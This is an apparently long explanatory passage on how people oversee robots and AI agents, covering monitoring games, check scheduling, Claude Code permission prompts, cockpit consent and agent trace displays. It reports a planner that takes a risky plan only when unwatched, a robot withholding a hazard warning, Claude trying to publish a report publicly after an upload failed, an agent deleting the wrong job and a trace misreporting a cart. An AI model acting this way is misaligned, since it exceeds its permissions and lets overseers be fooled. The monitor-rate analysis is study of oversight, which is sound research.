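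Sengupta and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, had raised a related worry in 2019. They warned that a robot could behave safely until the human stopped watching, then break that trust when the stakes were high. Trust-aware planning follows the same order, with expected plans first and more efficient ones later, although nothing in it makes the robot wait for high stakes. An operator who is no longer watching can't tell whether the later plans come from better knowledge or from a mistake.

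The operator has one advantage in this model, because the planner knows how often they watch but not whether they are watching now. An operator who watches a random 10 per cent of runs will see an efficient plan after ten runs on average. A planner that could detect when the operator had looked away could avoid even these spot checks.

### How much monitoring is enough

Sengupta and colleagues use a monitoring game to study how often an operator must check on the robot to make it follow the safe plan every time. The game uses the robot that brings coffee and a parcel, either in two deliveries or on a single tray. The operator can read the plan before the run, watch the run, or do neither. The robot doesn't know whether the operator objects to the tray. The table gives the robot's losses if the operator does object.

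| Robot's plan | Operator reads the plan | Operator watches the run | Operator does not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deliveries | 17.80 | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| Single tray | 23.54 | 26.54 | 13.54 |

If the robot plans to use the tray and the operator looks, the operator stops the robot, which then receives a penalty of 20 for not reaching the goal. If the run has already started, the robot has also wasted some work.

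The game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of fixed choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. If the operator never reads the plan, the robot uses the tray. If the robot always uses the tray, the operator does better by reading the plan. If the operator always reads the plan, the robot does better with two deliveries. If the robot always makes two deliveries, the operator saves effort by not reading the plan.

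The way out is for the operator to look at random. Let n be the chance that the operator doesn't look and r the chance that they watch the run. The rest of the time, they read the plan. The robot prefers two deliveries if the tray would cost it more on average:

23.54 × (1 − n − r) + 26.54r + 13.54n > 17.80

This simplifies to 10n − 3r < 5.74. Sengupta and colleagues call the line where the two sides are equal the trust boundary. As long as the operator looks often enough to stay on the right side of it, the robot has no reason to use the tray, even on runs nobody checks.

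An operator who only reads plans has to read about 43 per cent of them, while one who only watches runs has to watch about 33 per cent. At the costs given earlier (0.95 to read a plan and 8 to watch a run), reading still costs much less, averaging about 0.40 per job against 2.6 for watching.

Checks that never find a problem can still be needed to prevent one. The operator of the database move had good reason to drop checks on things that never go wrong. In the monitoring game, however, every check finds two deliveries because the robot expects checks, and if the operator stops checking, the robot will switch to the tray. So the operator has to commit to a rate of checking and keep to it, without revealing which jobs they will check.

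The figures of 43 and 33 per cent hold only if the operator objects to the tray, and in the example only half of operators do. If the robot treats both kinds of operator as equally likely, using the tray has an average cost of 18.54 when the operator reads the plan, since half the time nobody stops it. The operator then has to read about 85 per cent of plans to keep the robot on two deliveries, which removes most of the saving from occasional monitoring.

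Random checks also steer the planner away only from risks it can predict. The robot's model accounts for the fact that some operators would stop the tray. If the model misses a fault in a plan, the prospect of a check won't lead the robot to choose another plan. An operator who reads 43 per cent of plans will then catch at most 43 per cent of such errors.

Sengupta and colleagues tested how people approach the problem without help. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The students could see the payoffs for each combination of choices, and the best answer was to monitor for 19.62 minutes. In the first of five trials, 5 students came close to this and 18 monitored more than they needed to. The other 9 monitored too little, so the robot took the risky plan and they earned less. After feedback on each trial,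 most students moved towards the best answer. But 15 students with good average results kept experimenting, and sometimes took large losses after cutting their monitoring too far.

Of the 31 participants who answered a question about it, 24 said they would follow software that gave them the best strategy. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019), a retitled and extended version of the paper, reports a second study in which suggesting the calculated strategy improved people's monitoring. A journal version, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2025), followed. Software that recommends a strategy would need accurate values for the robot's costs. If it overestimated the robot's penalty for being stopped, it would recommend too little monitoring.

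### Letting the planner ask for review

In the monitoring game, the operator alone decides when to look, but some newer models also let the machine ask for oversight. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an agent that can act or ask at each step, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the agent can't gain by acting without asking when doing so makes the human worse off. The first is that a shared quantity tracks what each side gains or loses when it changes its own behaviour. The second is that being asked has no separate benefit for the human. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, but then the result is almost true by definition.

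They also prove a weaker result for cases where the two sides value outcomes slightly differently. If the two valuations never differ by more than d, the human is sure to benefit from the agent acting alone only when the agent gains more than 2d. In the invented case, the planner gains 4 by using the efficient plan unwatched, so the guarantee holds only if d is below 2. If one side leaves out a 5 per cent chance of losing 200, the valuations differ by 10, which is well over that limit.

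In a simulated grid with lava on the agent's usual path, the agent and its overseer learned to avoid every unsafe step, with interventions about 28 per cent of the time. Overman and Bayati also tested 144 tasks in which an agent uses tools such as email and payment services. Language models played both the agent and the human, so the tests don't show whether people would learn the same division of work.

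Even identical rewards don't guarantee that a warning gets through. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing and that the load will fall. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. A safe retrieval is worth 430 points and a hazardous one loses 840, so the operator expects to gain

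0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead. Asking costs 100 points. If the operator doesn't treat a request as a sign of danger, they will approve the plan anyway, so the robot saves the 100 points and brings down the load.

If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the retrieval when asked, and the average gain is 96 points, even allowing for the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values. Unlike choosing an expected plan, asking gives the operator information they could not have got by watching from the floor. But the operator would step in only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34 per cent. If the robot asked before every retrieval, the operator's estimate would stay at 30 per cent, and they would approve the hazardous plan along with the safe ones.

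## How often to ask for approval

A designer who wants the operator to approve a machine's work has to choose when to ask. There are three common arrangements.

| Arrangement | When the operator decides | What the operator can judge | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-level approval | Once, before the first step | The planned steps | The whole run |
| Action-level approval | Before each step | The next step and the results so far | That step |
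| Checks at chosen points | After each group of steps | The results of the group | The steps that follow |

Unlike the other two, checks at chosen points show the operator what happened instead of what the agent intends to do, but by then the steps in the group have already run.

### How people look for an agent's mistakes

Before building their scheduler, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use three existing AI agents for five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task, but in the other four they looked only after the agent had finished.

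Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the agent had spent the whole run producing something far from the request, when it could have paused earlier for clarification. But another participant would rather do a task themselves than check every step. Some agents let the user interrupt at any time, but six participants said they still would not know when to look.

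When something went wrong, most participants handled it in the same order. They compared the final screenshot with what they wanted (confirmation), then read the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one (diagnosis). They explained the mistake to the agent (correction) and waited while it repeated the work from that step (redo). All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Two experienced players of the cooking game instead jumped straight to the likely trouble spots, and in two of the invoice trials the participant found it easier to repair the spreadsheet by hand.

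In this confirmation-diagnosis-correction-redo pattern, a late check leaves the user more steps to search for the error and the agent more work to repeat.

### The expected time of a schedule

Zhou and colleagues turn the pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

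T(i, j) = C + A × B(j) + Σ Pₘ × [D × (m − i) + F + R × (j − m + 1) + B(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The values in the table come from the researchers' simulations of the image-editing task, in which each step has a chance p = 0.91 of being correct.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Time for the user to confirm the result at a check | 10 seconds |
| D | Time to inspect one step during diagnosis | 3 seconds |
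| R | Time for the agent to redo one step | 10 seconds |
| F | Time to explain the mistake to the agent | Left out |
| A | Chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct | p^(j − i) |
| Pₘ | Chance that the first error is at step m | p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) |
| B(x) | Lowest expected time from confirmed step x to the end | Calculated |

The user spends C at every check. If all the steps are correct, the task continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects every step from i + 1 to m and explains the mistake, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The result is then confirmed only up to step m − 1, and the corrected step can fail again. Under the model's assumptions, one wrong step also makes every later step wrong.

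F adds to the total time but doesn't affect where the checks should go, because every error needs an explanation no matter when the user finds it.

### Twelve steps of image editing

In the experiment, the image-editing task had 12 steps. The scheduler starts at the end, where a check is compulsory, and works backwards. With one step left, it has only one option:

B(11) = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + B(11))

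B(11) appears on both sides because the agent may get the step wrong again, and the solution is 12.3 seconds.

The scheduler could place a check after any of the four remaining steps, but a single check after step 12 is best. The next table shows the consequences of an error under that choice.

| First wrong step | Chance | Diagnosis | Redo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0% | 3 s | 40 s | 43 s |
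| 10 | 8.2% | 6 s | 30 s | 36 s |
| 11 | 7.5% | 9 s | 20 s | 29 s |
| 12 | 6.8% | 12 s | 10 s | 22 s |

On average, these errors add 10.5 seconds to the 10-second check. Each repair needs another check, which may find another error, so B(8) comes to 26.6 seconds.

Continuing back to the start puts checks after steps 4, 8 and 12. Finding an error in the first step and redoing the work now takes 43 seconds, compared with 123 seconds with one check at the end. The table below compares the expected times, leaving out the agent's first run and the explanations of mistakes, which take equally long under every schedule.

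| Schedule | Expected time |
|---|---|
| A check after every step | 147 seconds |
| Checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 | 78 seconds |
| One check at the end | 116 seconds |

Moving the first check one step earlier or later adds less than a second. Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations comparing their schedule with random ones, in which every step had the same chance of being followed by a check, and ran each 5,000 times. Too few checks led to long repairs, and too many wasted time on confirmation. Their schedule did only slightly better than random checks at the best rate, so most of the benefit comes from getting the number of checks about right.

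These figures follow the printed formula. It doesn't reproduce the schedule in the paper's five-step example, so the researchers' program may compute some term differently.

The right number of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a 16-step version of the task, the scheduler places a check after nearly every step if accuracy per step is 70 per cent or lower. At 99 per cent, it schedules only the final check. When accuracy varies within the task, with four steps in the middle at 75 per cent and the rest at 90 or 95 per cent, the scheduler places checks closer together around the weak steps. When confirmation is slower towards the end, it spaces the later checks further apart.

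### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent with preset speed and mistakes. Each participant did three kinds of task (shopping, image editing and the cooking game) twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The two versions of each task had an error in the same place but different content, so that participants couldn't reuse a remembered answer. A seventh trial had no error, to keep participants from expecting one every time.

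Scheduled checks cut the average task time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The reduction was 17 per cent for shopping, 16 per cent for the game and 7 per cent for image editing, but it depended mostly on where the error was. Participants finished about 29 per cent sooner when the error was early and about 2 per cent sooner when it was in the middle. When it was late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 per cent slower.

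Every paired trial contained an error, which favours the scheduled checks. At the accuracies the researchers used to set the schedules, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs the intermediate checks would only add time. The average saving in real use would therefore be smaller, unless early errors are especially common.

The measured time also includes the agent's own running time, which made up 78 per cent of the total. Confirmation made up 13 per cent and diagnosis 9 per cent. Someone who does other work while the agent runs may care more about interruptions than about a shorter wait. Seven trials at the reported average would last nearly 29 minutes, but the researchers say sessions lasted about 15, so participants may not have sat through all of the agent's running time.

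Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Seventy-seven per cent disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Several said that when a problem appeared at the end of a long run, they had no idea where to start looking. The experiment didn't include a check after every step, so the evidence against doing so comes from the simulations and the eight people in the first study.

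### When a check misses the error

Under the formula, a check always catches any error present. But some errors had already survived checks in the first study. In three trials of the cooking game, for example, participants saw a wrong result but couldn't trace it. They had noticed that the agent kept working after its first mistake, and expected it to correct itself.

A user who misses an error at one check will also look for it in the wrong steps later. Suppose the agent selects the wrong object in step 2 of the image-editing task, and the user overlooks this at the check after step 4. The scheduler now counts the first four steps as correct. If the picture looks wrong at step 8, the user will search steps 5 to 8 and won't find the original mistake.

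More checks could still help if people looked at the whole result each time. If a user catches 80 per cent of errors at each check, the chance of missing an error in step 2 is 20 per cent with one check and 0.8 per cent with three independent checks. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that people review the whole result each time. Each confirmation took 38 per cent less time under the schedule, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to participants considering only the most recent steps. An older error may therefore be checked only once.

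Most participants believed that the intermediate checks reduced errors (81 per cent) and prevented harmful ones (83 per cent). Those beliefs may be correct, but the study didn't test them. The researchers measured time and opinions, and didn't report how many errors participants missed.

Like the planner in the database example, the scheduler minimises only time, even though it exists to arrange review. When each step is 99 per cent reliable, it can recommend a single check after 16 steps, by which point about 15 per cent of runs would contain an error. That may not matter if the agent can redo the work in a few seconds. But if the third step sent an email to the wrong person, the formula includes only the time to diagnose the mistake and redo the steps.

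More frequent checks wouldn't solve this problem, because each check comes after the steps it covers. In the 12-step task, if the last step sends the finished picture to a client, the check after step 12 comes too late to stop it. An irreversible step needs approval before it runs, however reliable the agent is.

### Fifty permission prompts

In its manual mode, Claude Code pauses before it runs a command and asks the user to approve it. This is action-level approval, and a long session can include dozens or hundreds of requests.

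When people are asked for approval often, they usually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. An early post on its automatic reviewer said that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, and Anthropic reported alongside it that 39 per cent of plans were rejected. The company doesn't say how many of those plans were bad.

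Both rates are also per decision, and a session usually has many more prompts than plans. A session with one plan and 50 prompts would average 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands. So the rates don't show that one decision on a plan does more than all the prompts together.

The company's test with seeded dangerous commands is a better measure. The catch rate was 13.6 per cent overall, but it fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

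The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because users let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Judging by these figures, a designer who cut the number of prompts from 50 to five and changed nothing else could expect users to stop, at best, about one dangerous command in six.

The decline is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same person early and late. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, or had sessions with more routine commands. Anthropic, which was testing its own product, doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the command at random. If it didn't, some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could reflect which testers were still answering prompts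 by the 50th.

The test environment may have made people less careful than they would be with their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Separating these influences would require a study on people's own projects, with several seeded errors per person.

The automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the commands by itself. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised that by only about half a percentage point, because the testers stopped just six commands that the reviewer would have let through.

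Some users respond to too many prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point used the mode that skips all permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A designer who asks for approval of every action therefore can't count on users to review each one. Some will approve requests without considering them, and others will turn the requests off, including the useful ones.

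### Pilots who agreed to more than they noticed

Asking for approval less often would not help an operator who reads a proposal carefully and still can't tell what it will do. The pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* were often in this position.

*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes goal conflicts from implementation conflicts. In a goal conflict, the instruction from air traffic control is wrong for the situation. It may break another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automated systems do more or less than the pilot expects, or carry it out in an unwanted way. The researchers also varied time pressure and whether the display used text or graphics.

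Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of the kind of conflict that pilots missed most, where the automation does more than they expect. When the pilot of a Boeing 757 selects a different landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions irrelevant. But if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to observe the restrictions that the computer deleted when the pilot agreed to the change.

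Pilots often missed this because they tend to check whether the system is doing what they expect. A pilot who expects a new runway confirms that it appears, and then has no reason to open the page where the restrictions are missing. Even among pilots who looked at one page cluttered with similar-looking numbers, nearly a quarter failed to see the error on it.

Automation that saved the pilots work also removed a chance to notice problems. In the same research, one version of the system loaded air traffic control instructions directly into the flight computer and autopilot controls. Pilots who used it were less aware of the aircraft's current altitude and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above it. When the aircraft began to climb, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the numbers by hand seems to have worked as an unofficial check.

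Trust and experience had less obvious effects. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a dissertation on what appears to be the same experiment, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control missed more conflicts. This makes sense, since they had less reason to question an instruction. Surprisingly, pilots with low trust in the automation were also worse at detecting conflicts, perhaps because they used the automation less and were worse at predicting it. Pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the system handled an instruction wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

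A second request for consent would have barely helped the pilot whose restrictions were deleted, because it would have been about the same runway. The pilot needed to know that agreeing to the runway also meant agreeing to the deletion.

### What one approval can cover

These findings give some support to asking for fewer, larger decisions. In the timing model, three checks take about half as long as 12. Claude Code's users reject plans far more readily than commands, and its testers did worse after many prompts. Olson concludes from the cockpit research that procedures should focus on finding errors while the pilot is giving instructions, because monitoring afterwards often fails. This supports making a careful decision before the run. However, no study here gave people the same errors both in a plan and in a series of separate prompts, so it is still an inference that people catch more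 errors when they approve a plan.

The strongest reason to ask for approval once, for the whole plan, is that an operator who makes one decision can spend several minutes on it and see how the steps fit together. An operator who makes fifty decisions of a few seconds each may spend just as long without ever seeing the whole plan.

The operator can approve only the choices that are already in the plan. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude had to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload failed, and Claude's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A user reading the plan beforehand would have seen only an upload to an internal drive and had no reason to object. In this case, the company's safeguards blocked the step, and the user could decide what to do next.

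Vague instructions also leave choices for later. In another example from Anthropic, a user asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent searched the company's computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. "Cancel the job" would have looked fine in a plan, but the risk was in choosing which job to cancel, and the agent could do that only after seeing the list of jobs.

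Corrections cause a similar problem. When a user of Zhou and colleagues' system finds an error, the agent may replan the rest of the task, and the scheduler then recalculates where to place the checks. The user's approval of the original plan as a whole would not cover the new steps. Asking for approval again after every small correction would bring back the repeated prompts, but never asking again would let the agent replace most of the plan after one approval.

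An approval also becomes a weaker check as time passes. Olson points out that a pilot may enter a route before the aircraft leaves the gate, and a mistake in it may have no effect until many hours into the flight. By then the pilot may have forgotten what to expect, or a relief crew may have taken over. An agent that works overnight creates the same problem, because the person who looks in the morning may have forgotten, or never known, what someone approved the evening before.

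Including limits in the plan is one way to deal with these gaps. The operator could approve an upload to a named drive and require the agent to stop if the upload fails, or approve the cancellation of one job by its number. The agent would then ask for another decision only before going outside those limits. Such requests would be rare if the plan was good, and the operator would know that each one meant something had changed.

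If an agent asks for new approval only when it departs from the approved plan, something has to detect the departure. An agent that mistakes a similarly named job for the one it should delete has no reason to ask, because it hasn't detected any departure. If the approval names job 4127 and the cluster refuses to delete any other, the wrong job isn't deleted. But the operator can't write such a limit for an event that nobody foresaw, so an irreversible step still needs separate approval when the agent reaches it.

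## What the operator is shown

An operator can judge only what the display shows. Most AI agents show a trace, which is a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. Suppose a trace has 200 steps, and one of them is wrong. At three seconds a step, reading the whole trace takes ten minutes. A ten-line summary takes half a minute, but each line covers 20 steps. If the agent read a price from the wrong row of a table, the summary will probably contain the line "Looked up the ticket prices", which is true but doesn't reveal the error.

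An error can be hard to spot in a full list and missing from a summary. Designers have therefore tried adding other information to the display, such as the requirements a result must meet, the assumptions and evidence behind it, the alternatives, and the planner's reasons.

### Ten wrong answers about an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

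Users of Magentic-UI can edit its plan before the run, take over the browser, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. The trace lists the planned steps and, under each one, describes every action with screenshots. Users can collapse a group of actions into a short summary. The answer appears at the end.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and working out what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

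These figures measure the combined performance of the person and the agent, so they don't show how often participants noticed problems. A participant could notice a problem and still fail to fix it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it recorded three items added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the trace.

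Other problems left no entry in the trace. The aquarium charges Washington residents less, and its website has a box for them to tick. An agent that leaves the box unticked has taken no action, so the omission does not appear in a list of actions. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the time.

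Nine of the twelve participants found parts of the trace verbose or repetitive. A longer trace would have made that worse and still would not have recorded the unticked box.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays, which they prepared by hand. Participants reviewed finished runs rather than plans, and could still see the full trace beside the display.

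The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. The third display listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct, such as a train search covering only Fridays. A designer can write it down before the run. An assumption is a decision that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

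| Display | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct on some tasks.

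The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but each display was tested on its own set of tasks, and only two tasks in each set had wrong answers. A single unusually obvious error could explain the list's entire six-judgement lead over the flowchart.

The requirements display produced the better result but also took more time. Participants consulted the original trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Some found the list confusing because it separated facts from the order in which the agent had found them. That confusion may have helped by sending them back to the details.

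Participants ranked the original Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference but first for checking an answer. They seem to have recognised that it gave them the most to check.

### Why a sensible process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This was the most prominent pattern of overreliance in the second study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that displays focused on the process made it worse.

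A good process can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. In the recipe task, opening the site and looking for tuna appetisers was a sensible approach, but in most of the failed attempts the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section. A flowchart box labelled "Search the recipe site" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled down.

An overview of the process makes it easier to notice that a step is missing. In one task, the answer depended on whether a reviewer had children. One participant rejected a wrong answer because no step in the flow of decisions involved reading the review to find out.

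Visible evidence also misled some people, who accepted a wrong answer because the display contained the kind of information they would have looked for themselves. When one claim had several supporting screenshots, some participants did not open them all. A screenshot of the right page shows that the agent visited it, but the reviewer still has to check that the number on the page matches the one in the answer.

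Like Olson's pilots, these reviewers stopped looking once they found what they expected. An unfamiliar process could make them more careful. One participant in the second study said they double-checked when the agent took a path they would not have taken.

### Faster and more confident

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the original trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item highlighted the relevant text and screenshot.

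Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the second study.

They report most results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, the typical spread of the individual results:

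g = correction × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

Participants who caught an error took 270.8 seconds on average with the original trace and 229.6 with the new display. The effect size, g, is this difference divided by the spread of about 61.7 seconds, then multiplied by a correction of about 0.97 because small samples tend to exaggerate the result. This gives g = 0.97 × (−41.2) ÷ 61.7, or about −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

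| Measure | Original trace | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they saw the original trace or the new display. They made two more correct judgements with the new display because they rejected no right answers, whereas they rejected two with the original trace.

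People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display than with the original trace. With the original trace, people who accepted a right answer were about 1.4 points more confident than people who accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.71 and 4.82. Confidence would therefore no longer have helped anyone decide which approvals to recheck, which is one reason it is a poor measure of review.

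All of these estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the time to catch an error runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, so it includes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large improvement. The interval for confidence after a missed error only just excludes zero.

The test conditions may also have hidden a difference. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which they might not do in everyday use. They also had a target of five minutes per answer.

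The green ticks are a plausible cause of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the display showed a tick. The reviewer then saw the agent's mistake repeated in a more convincing form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing the display together with methods that make reviewers think before they rely on the machine.

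Reviewers also chose to check the easy parts. Nine of the twelve reviewers verified parts with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and some of them missed errors elsewhere. A list of requirements encourages this habit if it mixes trivial items with important ones. One participant in the second study suggested putting unverified requirements and important assumptions where people would see them first.

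### The odds of a safe landing

A display can also direct people's attention by showing an estimate of risk. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends airports for aircraft that cannot land at their planned destination. It estimates the risk of each option from the weather, the terrain, the runway and the aircraft's condition.

In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground dispatchers. In each of six scenarios, the pilots had to divert six aircraft under time pressure. The simplest display showed the recommended airport and runway. A second version added the chance of landing on the first attempt, and a third also gave the reasons for the recommendation. Pilots could open the underlying weather reports and approach charts in every version.

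Half of the aircraft were low-risk, with a recommended landing that had at least an 80 per cent chance of success. For the others, the best option had a 40 to 65 per cent chance. The table shows how often pilots looked at airports other than the recommended one.

| Display | Low-risk aircraft | High-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With the odds of landing | 38% | 76% |
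| With the odds and the reasons | 37% | 78% |

When pilots saw only the recommendation, they looked for alternatives about equally often for low-risk and high-risk aircraft. When they also saw the odds, they looked half as often for low-risk aircraft but kept looking when the aircraft was high-risk. They also opened the weather reports and charts less often, with the rate falling from 62–65 per cent to 28–44 per cent.

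Showing the reasons made no significant difference to either kind of checking once the odds were on the screen. Trust was highest when the reasons were shown and lowest when only the recommendation was shown.

Sadler and colleagues take the higher trust and reduced checking as evidence that such displays help people rely on automation. If the odds are accurate, pilots save time on safe landings and use it on risky ones. But if the planner gave a dangerous landing a 90 per cent chance of success, pilots would probably check it as rarely as they checked the safe ones. The experiment can't show how many such errors they would catch, because the recommended airport was always the best one by the planner's calculation.

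The abstract also reports that agreement with the planner increased with the amount of explanation, but the display's effect on agreement was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, between 73 and 95 per cent.

Pilots had to open several menus to find the weather and charts they needed to check the planner's advice. Many asked for this information to appear beside the recommendation. That would make checking easier without asking pilots to trust the planner more, but Sadler and colleagues did not test this change.

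### Showing the planner's objective

A later version of the diversion planner showed the factors in its decision and the weight it gave each one. This makes the planner's objective visible, so an operator can notice if an important factor is missing or has too little weight.

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, gives the example of a passenger who needs urgent medical care. The planner recommended Cheyenne, although Denver was closer to the aircraft. The table of factors showed that this was because Cheyenne's trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport, while Denver's was further from its own. An operator who cared more about landing quickly could see which part of the reasoning to question.

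Four dispatchers and two pilots tried the planner with and without these features, which also included electronic checklists. All six preferred the version with the features. Their confidence in the diversions they chose rose from 6.33 to 7.83 on a nine-point scale. Their ratings of the planner's recommendations did not change significantly, though with six people only a large change would have been significant.

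These are ratings, so they can't show whether the participants chose better airports. A table of factors could help an operator notice when the planner has left something out, but it could also make a poor choice look well considered.

### When the recommended route is wrong

Experiments with a machine that sometimes gives bad advice come closer to measuring the catch rate. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, two of them without a crew. When a possible threat appeared on the map, a planning program called RoboLeader suggested another route, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also had to answer messages and watch for threats.

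In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, a related paper on the convoy task, RoboLeader's route suggestions were right about two-thirds of the time. The researchers gave each participant one of three levels of detail about RoboLeader's reasoning and counted how many wrong suggestions each person accepted.

The researchers ran two experiments that differed in what participants knew about the area. In the first, the map showed possible events only on the current route. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning reduced complacent behaviour, which the researchers measured by how many wrong suggestions participants accepted. But adding ambiguous information encouraged complacency again and worsened performance.

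In the second experiment, the map showed events on both the current and suggested routes. Access to the reasoning now had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more than in the first experiment. Ambiguous information again appeared harmful, as participants decided faster and performed worse.

The results probably differed because reasons help most when they contain something the operator doesn't already know. In the first experiment, participants could learn about the alternative route only from RoboLeader, but in the second they could look at the map. If so, reasons work like the corrections to the operator's model in explicable planning, and a reason that repeats what the operator can already see doesn't correct that model.

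Adding detail for its own sake is risky because ambiguous information does harm. An operator who can't tell what a fact means for the decision has an extra reason to leave the decision to the machine.

People can accept a wrong suggestion because they barely looked at the information or because they misunderstood it. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, another paper from the convoy research, tracked eye movements to distinguish the two. The difference matters for design because clearer wording can reduce misunderstanding only if people read it.

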